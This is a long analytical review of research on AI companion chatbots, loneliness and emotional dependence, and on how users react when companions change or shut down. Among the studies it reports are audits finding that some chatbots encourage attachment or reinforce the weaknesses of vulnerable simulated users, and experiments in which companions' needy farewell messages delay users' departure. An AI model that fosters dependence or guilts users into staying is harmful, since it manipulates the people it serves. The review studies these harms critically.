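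A fixed difference between lonely and sociable people cannot easily explain why loneliness and chatbot use would predict later changes in each other. Folk and Dunn's results point to reverse causation, because both of their measures predicted greater chatbot use four months later. Reverse causation is therefore the best-supported directional link, and it weakens any claim based on measuring use and wellbeing at the same time. Such claims include the displacement finding in the year-long Character.AI survey and the correlations with heavy use in the MIT and OpenAI trial.

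People who used chatbots more were more emotionally isolated four months later, and reverse causation does not explain this. Displacement might, if chatbots took up time people would have spent with others, but so might a gradual problem such as worsening depression, which could first lead a person to a chatbot and then isolate them further. Randomised trials can rule out the second explanation, and so far they have not found that chatbots damage people's relationships. Folk and Dunn also found no significant fall in social connection after greater chatbot use, although displacement should eventually reduce it.

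Chatbots may displace time with other people only beyond a certain amount of use, since three hours a day could crowd out a friendship but ten minutes hardly could. Zhang and colleagues asked how many hours people spent with chatbots and with other people, using matching categories. But they combined chatbot time with pride, routine and regret in a single intensity score, so their main results do not show whether in-person contact drops sharply among the few who chat for more than three hours a day.

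The evidence also varies between populations. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large study of Japanese adults in which people who used AI companions had higher wellbeing, especially if they were lonely. In Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, researcher Talayeh Aledavood says the effects depend heavily on context and that people should not assume that what feels good now will benefit them later.

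For the average user, any lasting harm appears to be small. Most people wouldn't notice an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, and it could disappear if unhappiness drives use more than the reverse. But researchers would also find a small average effect if companions helped some heavy users and seriously harmed others.

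## Why similar use helps some people and harms others

The small average effect that Zhang and colleagues found over a year could hide benefits for some heavy users and harm to others. Pang and colleagues interviewed people who benefited and people who were harmed, and they offer the AI Amplifier Effect as an explanation.

In their account, the user writes the character, chooses which replies to keep and sets much of the emotional tone, so the companion's replies amplify whatever the user brought to it. The same feedback loop therefore encourages recovery in someone who is trying to get over a bad relationship, and gives someone who is avoiding other people a comfortable way to keep doing so.

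Companions sometimes produce messages that challenge their users. Orion once generated a message scolding its user for overworking and mentioning her fast heart rate. Pang and colleagues think such friction may be therapeutic for a person who wants to heal, but that a person who is avoiding others may find a simulated argument easier than a real one.

### Intel's user and Snow's user

The most detailed story of recovery comes from a woman aged 25 to 34 who called her chatbot Intel. Her ex-boyfriend had been jealous, controlling and sometimes violent, and he had cheated on her. After they broke up, she was depressed and had suicidal thoughts, but she missed him. She was reluctant to give a chatbot his personality until she saw friends on social media saying that AI could be tamed. She then told Intel things she had never managed to say to her ex, and gradually turned the copy of him into a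 partner who guided her.

At the interview, 11 months into the relationship, she described herself as "extremely confident and sunny". She used to lose her temper over complaints at work, and said that talking them through with Intel had taught her to stay calm. However, she may have withdrawn from people in general while recovering from one man. Pang and colleagues list her among the participants who tended to avoid socialising, and she said she had lost hope in human relationships.

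Snow's user, a woman in the same age group, had been with her AI partner for 18 months. She was out of work because of poor health and began using AI as an outlet for her feelings. She suspected she had narcissistic personality disorder, which involves a strong need for admiration and little empathy. She liked to tell Snow off over trivial things and enjoyed its constant apologies.

She said she had become more selfish, that her friends found her calculating, and that she got upset as soon as anyone disagreed with her. Her human partner, friends and therapist had all noticed a change for the worse. She had also used AI to simulate her dog, and then spent less time with the real one. She wanted to abandon the real dog, and said her partner was the one stopping her.

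Her therapist first suggested chatting with AI to relieve her feelings, but later advised her not to rely on it so much. She said she could not accept this. The AI had to be on her side, and she could not see that she might be in the wrong.

### Three conditions

Pang and colleagues identify three conditions that influence whether the loop helps or harms:

- the state in which the user arrives: people who want to heal tend to benefit, while people seeking refuge from the difficulties of human relationships tend to withdraw further;
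- self-regulation: some users notice what the relationship is doing to the rest of their lives and step back when they need to;
- contact with other users: friends who also have AI partners offer a view from outside the relationship.

All three are plausible, but the interviews give each mixed support. Intel's user and Snow's user both arrived in distress and wanted relief. Snow's user even had a therapist's recommendation, which ought to count as an intention to get better.

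Self-regulation seemed to help some participants, who realised that they were socialising less and made an effort to see more people. But being able to notice a problem doesn't guarantee being able to act on it. Snow's user frankly described how she had changed and carried on anyway. Stepping back is also easier for someone who is less attached, so self-regulation may partly be a sign that the loop is weak.

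One woman posted songs and mock advertisements that she had made with her AI partner, Zero. The posts put her back in touch with old friends and led to new friendships, including one with Warm's user, who made a point of helping people who had become too closed off with their AI partners. The community of users also draws people into AI relationships. Of the 30 participants, 21 mentioned an influencer who had posted about her own AI boyfriend, and other people's posts gave Intel's user the idea of taming a copy of her ex. The study cannot show what happens without contact with other users, because everyone in it had posted or commented about their AI partner at least ten times.

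### What would count against the amplifier

Pang and colleagues worked out each person's course in hindsight, so the amplifier explanation would have fitted the opposite outcomes just as well. It therefore does not explain why one woman improved and the other did not. If Snow's user had recovered, her therapist's suggestion would have looked like the start of healing, and if Intel's user had got worse, copying a violent ex would have looked like a refusal to let go.

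The study's rules for labelling interviews make this problem worse. Pang and colleagues define their positive theme as the loop intensifying "growth-oriented" trajectories and their negative theme as the loop intensifying "withdrawal-oriented" ones. But coders could apply the label for growing self-centredness if someone attributed the change to the AI relationship, without evidence that the person had been self-centred before. No label covers people whose trajectory changed direction, so someone who was doing well when they started using the AI and then withdrew would still count as a case of amplification.

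Some participants were also reported as both helped and harmed. One woman was proud to "no longer need to rely on any men or friends". The researchers present this as empowerment, but they also list her among eight people whose reliance on AI had reduced their motivation to see friends and family. She may have been growing more confident while withdrawing socially, in which case there was no single trend for the AI to amplify.

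To test the claim, researchers would need to know where people were heading before they first used a companion. *The User-In-Context Framework* explains why a later measurement is not good enough. After hundreds of exchanges, a person is responding to a chatbot that their own behaviour helped to create, and their state of mind may partly be a result of using it.

Suppose one person's wellbeing would rise by 2 points a month without an AI companion, and another's would fall by 2 (these numbers are invented). The table shows what different explanations predict if both people start using a companion.

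| Account | Person who would have improved by 2 | Person who would have declined by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The companion amplifies the existing course | improves by 3 | declines by 3 |
| It harms everyone equally | improves by 1 | declines by 3 |
| It harms only people in decline | improves by 2 | declines by 3 |
| It cushions people in decline | improves by 2 | declines by 1 |

The struggling person declines under all four accounts, and by the same amount under three of them, so we can't use cases like Snow's user to tell which account is right. If the amplifier account is right, people who are already improving should also improve faster. The trial of warmer and colder companions proposed earlier would refute that account if the warmer ones slowed either the decline of people who were withdrawing or the progress of people who were recovering. Researchers would need the comparison group because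 people often start using a companion at a low point, and many would feel better 11 months after a breakup anyway.

The average results of the trial by Kirk and colleagues cannot show whether some people benefited while others were harmed, because gains and losses may have cancelled out. Opposite effects would widen the spread of people's scores, but only slightly. If half the people gained 0.2 standard deviations and half lost 0.2, regardless of where they started, the spread would grow by about 2%. With several hundred people in each group, a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

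### Attachment style

Attachment style is a more promising way to describe how users differ, because researchers can measure it without knowing whether use helped or harmed them. Securely attached people are comfortable with closeness, and avoidant people keep their distance. Anxiously attached people worry about rejection and seek reassurance, while ambivalent people both want closeness and fear it.

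In *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) surveyed 277 active companion users, recruited mainly from online Replika communities with the support of Replika's parent company. More than half talked to their companion several times a day. The researchers measured loneliness and intimacy with the AI on seven-point scales. To measure intimacy, they asked users, for example, whether the companion cared deeply for them and accepted them completely.

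| Attachment style | Share of users | Difference in intimacy per extra point of loneliness |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 55.2% | −0.17 (not significant) |
| Avoidant | 10.1% | +0.37 |
| Anxious | 18.1% | +0.10 (not significant) |
| Ambivalent | 16.6% | +0.26 |

Among users with avoidant or ambivalent attachment styles, lonelier people felt closer to their AI. Among securely attached users, lonelier people felt less close to it, but this trend could be due to chance. The evidence that the link between loneliness and closeness differs by attachment style is stronger, although the avoidant group contained only about 28 people.

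Ciriello and colleagues suggest that avoidant people can accept closeness from an AI because they control it and it cannot reject them. This would reverse their usual behavior, since they tend to hold back from intimacy. A supporter of the amplifier idea could answer that the AI strengthens their avoidance of other people. Both descriptions fit the same result, so measuring a trait in advance does not test the amplifier idea unless researchers also say beforehand what amplifying that trait would look like.

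The survey also measured intimacy but not wellbeing, so it cannot show whether avoidant users were better or worse off for feeling close to an AI. Because it collected data only once, it cannot show whether loneliness led to the intimacy, resulted from it, or both.

### Types of user

For *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship* (2025), Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes surveyed 404 regular companion users and sorted them by computer into seven types. The table shows how many standard deviations each type was from the average user. Problematic use covers signs such as losing control of one's use or feeling low when the chatbot is unavailable.

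| Type | Share of users | Session length | Loneliness | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-adjusted moderate | 23% | +0.19 | −0.63 | −0.28 |
| Fulfilled dependent | 18% | +0.68 | −0.24 | +0.75 |
| Lonely light | 15% | +0.05 | +0.60 | 0.00 |
| Lonely moderate | 14% | −0.27 | +0.68 | +0.59 |
| AI-wary light | 12% | −0.31 | −0.54 | −1.00 |
| Socially challenged frequent | 11% | −0.52 | +0.70 | +0.14 |
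| Disengaged light | 8% | −0.60 | −0.01 | −0.56 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that similar chatbot use can have very different outcomes. They compare fulfilled dependent users with lonely moderate users, who both scored high on problematic use but differed by almost a full standard deviation in loneliness. But the fulfilled dependent users, who were less lonely, had much longer sessions, so the two types did not use chatbots in the same way.

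The types are also less distinct than their names suggest. They scored −0.04 on a standard measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, meaning a typical user was about as close to another type as to their own. And because users were sorted partly by loneliness, some types were bound to be lonelier than others.

In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) sorted 467 users into five profiles based only on their relationship with the AI, such as how useful they found it and how much they felt it was part of themselves. The profiles ranged from people who treated the AI as a tool to people who had an intimate bond with it. People in the closer profiles felt much more cared for and connected, but loneliness differed only slightly across the profiles. It is therefore hard to tell how lonely someone is from the kind of relationship they have with an AI.

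Liu's survey includes a more direct test of whether use affects people differently. Longer sessions were associated with slightly more loneliness among people who were strongly drawn to someone close to them, but not among those who were less strongly drawn. If chatbots mainly deepened the isolation of people without close ties, we would expect the opposite pattern. The result does not support the amplifier idea, but it is only weak evidence against it because it only just reached significance in an exploratory analysis.

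### Social ties in later life

Stronger evidence against a simple amplifier comes from *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou, China. The 168 who used AI for companionship were less lonely than the others, and the gap was widest among people with few family and friends to rely on. On a loneliness scale from 3 to 9, users with relatively weak social ties scored 1.61 points lower than similar non-users, compared with 0.67 points lower for those with relatively strong ties.

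This looks like the last row of the table of invented numbers, in which a companion cushions people who are struggling. It also fits the large Japanese study mentioned earlier, in which the link between companion use and higher wellbeing was strongest among very lonely people. But the researchers in Guangzhou recruited people at health centres and community activities, where the most isolated would rarely go. People who tried a companion and felt no better may also have stopped using it, so those counted as users would be mainly the satisfied ones.

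Emotional dependence, by contrast, was associated with more loneliness. Among the 168 users, each extra point on a five-point dependence scale went with 0.75 points more loneliness, even after the researchers accounted for social ties and how often people used the AI. A two-point difference in dependence therefore corresponded to about 1.5 points of loneliness, more than the average gap between users and non-users. Dependence might make people lonelier, or lonelier people might come to depend on the AI more.

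A companion could also both help and harm the same person. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* distinguishes two possible routes. A supportive chatbot may ease a student's loneliness directly, but its undemanding conversations may also go with more anxiety around people, which could make the student lonelier later. Whether the student ends up better or worse off would depend on which route is stronger.

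### Harm that depends on the product

A rival to the amplifier explanation is that certain features harm certain people directly, rather than amplifying a course they were already on. Peanuts, for example, harm people who are allergic to them and nourish others. A chatbot that apologises whenever Snow's user tells it off could make her less tolerant of disagreement, even if she had been quite tolerant before.

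*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested how much chatbots differ when the user stays the same. A language model played 30 kinds of user, each combining one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or insecure attachment, with one of six aims, such as seeking reassurance or relying on the chatbot emotionally. Each simulated user had three conversations of up to ten turns with each of nine chatbots, 810 in total. Another model scored the chatbots' behaviour from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

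The results partly support Pang and colleagues. Chatbots behaved worst with simulated users who had psychosis or mania, and better with healthy ones. Their behaviour deteriorated as conversations went on. Weilnhammer and colleagues argue that support which is harmless for most people can reinforce a particular weakness in others. For example, constant reassurance may lead someone who fears abandonment to seek even more of it.

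But the chatbot mattered about as much as the user. Judging from the published test statistics, the choice of chatbot explained about 90% as much of the variation in scores as the user's vulnerability and aim did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.02 (lower is better), so it behaved almost equally well with every kind of user. The next best, GPT-5, averaged 3.02, and Grok 4 did worst. This contradicts the idea that the technology simply returns what the user puts in.

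The simulated users had instructions to provoke bad replies, and companies have since replaced most of these models. The audit shows that the product can determine whether a vulnerable person meets reinforcement or resistance. It does not show how much harm follows, because it scored only the replies and not their effect on anyone's life.

Differences in the amount of use complicate both accounts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people with existing vulnerabilities tend to use AI more heavily. Even if each hour with a companion harmed everyone equally, vulnerable people would suffer more overall because they spend more hours on it. To find out whether each hour also harms them more, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random.

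*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of the field, reports that dependence and displacement have been documented in some groups, but that nobody has established how often companions cause them in the wider population. The evidence is stronger for the conditional claim, that the same companion can suit one person and not another, than for the amplifier claim. Researchers cannot yet predict which users will end up like Intel's and which like Snow's.

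## Interrupting or slowing the loop

Companies have already interrupted the loop for large numbers of users, usually for reasons unrelated to attachment. In February 2023, Replika's developers removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. The change also affected adult subscribers outside Italy, some of whom felt their companion had rejected them. In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, many of whom had valued the older model's warmth. They protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI announced in early 2026 that in February it would stop letting other software use GPT-4o through its API.

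De Freitas and colleagues used the Replika and GPT-5 updates as natural experiments, analysing 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT from the 30 days before and after each update (Boles, 2026, *Chatbot attachment issues*). The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users of both said that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. About 20% of the posts expressing this kind of loss for Replika, and 15% for ChatGPT, also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed".

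The bigger change among Replika users fits the app's focus on intimacy, but the two events also differed in other ways. For example, Replika gave no warning, whereas OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance. The researchers classified language and did not diagnose anyone. A forum can also become gloomier because upset people post more often, even if nobody else feels worse.

### Thirty disruptions compared

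*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 disruptions on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026, found by searching for news about 79 widely downloaded apps and about services that had shut down. Eleven disruptions removed a character, a model or an entire service. Most of the others changed the underlying model or limited how much people could chat or what they could talk about. Companies gave adequate notice in only 10 cases and offered practical help, such as a way to export conversations, in only 8.

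For 19 of the events, the researchers collected about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. Software labelled each post or comment for signs of distress. The team then compared the level of distress after each change with the level predicted from the earlier trend. They used forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa to account for other things happening at the time.

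The table shows how the odds of a post expressing each kind of distress changed immediately after a disruption. The last two columns show how much larger the change was for certain events. A dash marks a result that did not pass the researchers' statistical threshold.

| | Average event | Extra rise if users lost a feature that supported the relationship | Extra rise if the company offered no practical help |
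|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | – | – |
| Stress | +5.8% | +12.3% | – |
| Depression | – | +9.7% | +7.7% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | +45.6% | – |
| Loneliness | – | +35.2% | +49.2% |

An 11.5% rise in the odds of a rare outcome is a small absolute change. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before a disruption, about 1.1% would afterwards. The averages probably also overstate the effect of a typical product change, because the researchers included most kinds of change only if users had visibly objected to it.

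The comparisons between events are more useful, though 19 events is a small number for separating four risk factors. Distress depended on whether people lost something they used to keep the relationship going, even if the app still worked. Loneliness rose most when companies offered no practical help, but this difference then shrank by about 3.8% a day, a rate at which it would disappear in ten or eleven days. Poor communication made no clear difference at first, but the odds of depressive language then rose about 1.4% a day faster. After changes that removed a relationship feature, the grief-related words in people's posts were more positive on average, which fits badly with the other results. The word list may be too crude to measure grief well.

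### Why effort can make the loss worse

An update can leave a persona prompt intact and still undo much of the work a user has put into a relationship. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 #Keep4o posts from 381 accounts on X over nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion and 13% described depending on it for work, including 6% that did both. Users had learned the model's quirks and built their prompts and routines around them. One compared using a new model to meeting a new person. In the feedback loop, the same effort now produced worse replies, but users still had the feelings that earlier replies had created.

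None of these studies measured how much people had invested before the change, so the evidence that investment makes the loss worse is indirect. People who invested heavily may also have been more emotional about their chatbots to begin with.

Repeated losses can make people stop investing. *The Fragility of AI Companionship* (2026) describes users who abandoned their companions after sudden personality changes and were tired of retraining new ones. One had given up on AI relationships altogether after the last AI boyfriend "broke down". In Rusbult's terms, people have less reason to stay once an update has destroyed what they invested, and less reason to start again if they expect another update to destroy the next companion.

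People also objected to having no choice. Among the 31 posts that used words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% contained demands about rights or fair treatment, compared with about 15% of the rest. Those 31 posts were no more likely than the others to express grief. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which classified about 57,000 posts from the same movement, also found people debating notice periods, the pace of retirement and the limits of a company's power over its models, as well as describing their experiences with GPT-4o.

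### Repairing the story or rebuilding the partner

In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) examined why the same update leads some people to grieve and others to troubleshoot. They used a language model to search 307,717 posts from five Reddit forums for accounts of a relationship with an AI ending or changing, then read about 800 of them closely.

Many users thought of the companion as separate from the technology that ran it. Those who blamed the company for a change tended to believe the real companion was still there, trapped behind a safety filter or possessed by a new model. These users asked for workarounds, pasted in old conversations or moved the character to another service. Users who thought the companion itself had changed were more likely to reflect on the relationship and accept that it was over.

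Blaming the company lets the user still see the companion as a loving partner, but it can also keep the user putting effort into the relationship. One person repeatedly loaded archives of old conversations into a chatbot, knowing that the character would fail again, and wrote, "I'm addicted and I can't stop this cyclical sequence of pain". The hope of getting the companion back was enough to keep this user trying, even without better replies.

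Users can rebuild a partner only if they believe it can exist somewhere else. When the app Soulmate shut down in 2023, the researcher Jaime Banks collected accounts from 58 users, many of whom tried to recreate their companions on other platforms. Lai found few such stories among the #Keep4o posts. One user wrote of a companion called Rui, "Without the 40, he's not Rui", meaning GPT-4o. Lai suggests that people who identified a companion with one model could only press OpenAI to restore it. This is plausible, but people who had happily moved to another service would also have had little reason to post under that hashtag.

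### How users leave

In *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) report how AI relationships ended for 16 young adults, apparently the same people they interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. Seven had broken up with an AI companion, and five of those had gone back.

Loneliness was a common reason for returning. One woman began to doubt that her companion's affection was genuine and stopped talking to him, but she missed having someone to tell about her day and compared being without him to drug withdrawal. A man who felt ashamed of his relationship left, then came back because he was lonely. Another returned after about a year and said he would need his AI companions less if he had a partner or a busier social life.

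Those who stayed away often described a change in their circumstances. One man used his companion to cope with exam stress and lost interest once the exams were over. A woman who turned to an AI after a breakup started seeing more of her friends and deleted the app about two months later. Another ended the relationship because her companion could discuss a film but not watch one with her.

In the simple model of the loop, a break in use changes neither the base effort nor the gain, so effort gradually recovers afterward. The end of the exams lowered the base effort because it removed the stress that had brought the man to the chatbot each evening.

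Leaving may also be easier early on. Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the interviews, four of them within three months. All ten ongoing relationships had lasted more than three months. This could be because people become more invested over time, or because those who never became very attached left sooner.

Deleting the app is one of the most common ways people try to quit, but Shen and colleagues found that it often fails. Replacing what the chatbot provided seemed to work better. People who used chatbots for escapist role-play mentioned writing stories, drawing, gaming or role-playing with other people, and one user replaced AI with "gratifying relationships". These accounts come from people who chose to post about quitting, so they cannot be used to estimate how often any method works.

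Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people who ended the relationship themselves seemed to move on more easily than those who lost a companion to an update. One person made strict rules against sending a last message or looking for a replacement character, and stressed the value of not coping alone. Another had come out as transgender with a companion's encouragement and left to live more fully offline. Choosing to leave may have helped by removing any doubt about what had happened and who had decided it. But people who chose to leave may already have been ready to.

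### Changing how effort affects the replies

A user's effort stays lower only if the gain or the base effort falls. In the earlier example, a person with a base of one hour and a gain of 0.9 settled at ten hours a week. Weakening any one of the three links by 10% would reduce the gain to 0.81 and the weekly effort to about five hours. Nobody has measured these quantities in real users, but the model helps show what each proposed change might do.

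Memory affects how much a user's effort leads to better-fitting replies. Namvarpour and colleagues propose letting users control what a companion remembers. A user could, for example, delete notes about a painful disclosure and keep practical ones. The trials by Kirk, Akbulut and their colleagues found that adding memory did little to increase attachment over up to a month, but neither trial tested user control over memory.

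User-controlled memory could also strengthen the loop. A devoted user might remove anything out of character and keep every tender exchange, which would make the replies fit better for the same effort. Such control might therefore help someone who wants more distance but deepen the attachment of someone who does not. Imposing less memory also has problems. When the companion app Chai tested a 14-day limit on visible chat history, users objected that they needed older conversations to revisit and resume earlier interactions.

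### Changing how replies affect feelings

A user can write a persona prompt that asks the companion to disagree, but the companion is still following the user's instructions. More independent disagreement would have to come from the model's training, the company's instructions or another person. The *FIGS* tests described earlier showed that instructions can make a model firmer without making it colder, but they did not measure how real users reacted.

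*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November, tests whether models resist a user who tries to turn an ordinary conversation into a close relationship. A language model played four invented users: a computer science student, a fiction writer, a lawyer and a recently widowed retiree. Each began with something ordinary, such as a homework question. In different versions, the user gradually came to treat the chatbot as a person, express attachment to it, rely on it instead of other people, or do all three. In a control version, the user did none of these.

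The researchers ran 800 conversations of up to 12 exchanges with eight models that were freely available in April 2026. Another model scored each reply from 0 (keeping a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the user's behaviour). The table shows the average overall score and how much the attachment score changed with each exchange when the user escalated in all three ways.

| Model | Average overall score | Change in attachment score per exchange |
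|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.14 | −0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.26 | −0.01 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39 | +0.04 |
| GPT-5 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.80 | +0.15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | +0.31 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.82 | +0.32 |
| Older fast Grok model | 0.99 | +0.23 |

When the user escalated in all three ways, overall scores rose significantly above the control for every model except the two Claude models. Large and small models from the same company behaved alike, which suggests that training choices matter more than size. If so, companies could make their models less encouraging.

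Claude Sonnet 4 both played the users and gave these scores, so it might have favoured other Claude models. A second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models almost identically, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the order. But the differences between models were much larger in Claude's scores, where the highest average was about seven times the lowest, than in GPT-5.2's, where it was 2.4 times. The two judges also reached different verdicts on 10 of the 24 comparisons that matched one kind of escalation with its corresponding score.

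*CoMPASS* measures models' replies, so it cannot show whether a firmer model leaves real people less attached. The simulated users also started from everyday requests, and a model that stays emotionally distant from someone with a homework question may behave differently if a persona prompt tells it to play a loving husband.

There is some reason to think disagreement could backfire. When ChatGPT began redirecting some emotionally sensitive conversations to different models, users complained that this interrupted established conversations. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that people interpreted such moments as the company silencing their companion and looked for ways around the restrictions. Users who take a challenge as an attack on their partner may do more relational labour instead of reflecting. A challenge that stays in character might be easier to accept, but none of these studies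 compared it with one that breaks character.

A company could also act on this link by stopping a companion from claiming to be lonely or begging the user to stay. In the farewell experiments described earlier, needy messages delayed people's departure, but the participants were new to the companion and had only one conversation with it. Nobody has yet removed such messages for established users and tracked their attachment over months.

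### Changing how feelings affect effort

Feedback on patterns of use would target the moment when strong feelings lead someone to reopen the app. For instance, a companion could tell a user that they had sought reassurance about the same worry every night that week. The software would first have to recognise the pattern.

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested that step in *From Reliance to Overreliance*. They analysed 114 conversation histories donated by 110 adult users of Character.AI and Replika, leaving out those that were only role-played stories. People labelled the conversations for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, and open-source language models detected 12 of them satisfactorily in at least one set-up. The researchers warn that the results may not generalise for behaviours that few users showed.

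At least one of these behaviours appeared in 63.2% of the conversations, but visible harm to the user or their relationships appeared in only 10.5%. If a system sent a warning after any such behaviour, at least five in six of the conversations with warnings would therefore show no visible harm. Nguyen and colleagues recommend graduated responses that depend on repeated or combined patterns. They tested detection but not whether telling users about a pattern changes what they do, and awareness alone did not stop Snow's user.

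Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University are also looking for the right moment to step in. According to Lindahl (2026) in *CMU Researchers Study Risks of AI Companionship*, they are studying court documents and simulated conversations to learn how unhealthy attachments develop. In the long term, they may alert users or change how the chatbot replies.

A gentler proposal is to give conversations natural stopping points. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) suggests letting teenagers finish a thought and save the conversation before they leave, rather than bluntly telling them to stop. It argues that disengaging is more constructive when users keep control over it. The proposal is based on teenagers' accounts of struggling to quit and still needs to be tested in a trial.

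### Making an ending less painful

Portability lets a user move a companion's history or character to another service. It does little to weaken the user's bond with the character, and may help that bond survive. But it means the user would lose less by leaving a company, which gives the company less power over them. When Inflection, which made the chatbot Pi, turned towards business customers, it let users export their conversations. The maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working after the company's own service ended.

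Do and colleagues counted both as practical help, along with refunds, farewell conversations and continued access to an old model. Loneliness rose less when companies offered some kind of help, but the study cannot show which kind worked. Companies that offer help may also handle the rest of a closure more carefully.

Warning people before an interaction with an AI ends is one of the few proposals with experimental support. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, people who received a warning felt less loss than people whose interaction stopped suddenly, and the difference was larger among those who were more attached. Companies also need to tell people what they will lose. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5, but a creative professional in Lai's sample still complained of losing GPT-4o without warning.

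In *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)*, Kelly, Moore and colleagues (2026) go further, borrowing from how therapists end treatment. Where possible, a mental health chatbot would reduce contact gradually, review what the person had learned and help them plan how to cope afterwards. If it had to stop suddenly, it would explain why, acknowledge the person's distress and point to other support. In one study of human counsellors, clients felt better prepared when they and the counsellor had agreed to end the counselling than when the counsellor had decided alone. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether such planning improves the results of AI support.

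### Protecting the bond or reducing dependence

Some of these proposals conflict. Kelly and colleagues suggest that continued access may be better for users than even a well-planned ending. Do and colleagues advise companies to preserve the features that support a relationship unless a change directly requires removing them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, by contrast, imagine companions that are temporary from the start. In one of their designs, the companion is a cloud that eventually suggests parting, reminds the user of skills they have practised and encourages them to use those skills with other people. They have not tested these designs with users.

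Someone who has confided in a companion for two years could suffer real distress if it disappeared, whatever its long-term effects. For someone who has not started using one, a companion that promises to stay forever may create an avoidable dependence. A company could therefore introduce limits for new relationships first and give existing users a choice, more notice and time to adjust. This would leave some people in relationships that are bad for them, at least for a while.

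Gradual change does not remove the conflict either. Character.AI first limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then ended that access in late 2025. Some users described the ban as "absolute hell". Critics of companions could cite this distress as evidence of attachment that justifies the ban, while users could cite it as a reason against the ban. Deciding who is right requires knowing how the teenagers fared months later, but Do and colleagues followed forums for only 14 days after each change.

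### What the law covers

Legal and safety rules can cause the losses described above. Safety or compliance was a reason for 15 of the 30 disruptions that Do and colleagues studied, although some of these involved copyright or app-store policies. Italy fined Replika's parent company €5 million in 2025, and Boles reports that the app is still banned there. A ban ends the loop for people who obey it, but it doesn't address the loneliness that may have led them to the app.

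California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, does little to interrupt the loop. Companies must tell people that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human, and must have a procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts. Pang's participants already knew that they were talking to software, so the disclosure would probably have made little difference to them. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. The reminder acts on the link between feelings and effort, but only during very long sessions, so a teenager who talked to a companion for an hour every night would never see it.

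In December 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, proposed broader rules in draft measures on human-like interactive AI. One provision concerns how replies affect feelings and would forbid companies from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Others concern how feelings lead to further use and would require companies to watch for signs of dependence, prompt users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without obstruction. Users could also delete their chat histories, which would remove some of the material their earlier effort had given the chatbot.

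The draft also requires companies to handle the withdrawal of a feature properly, for example by giving advance notice. SB 243 has no such requirement, so a company can comply with it and still replace a user's companion without warning.
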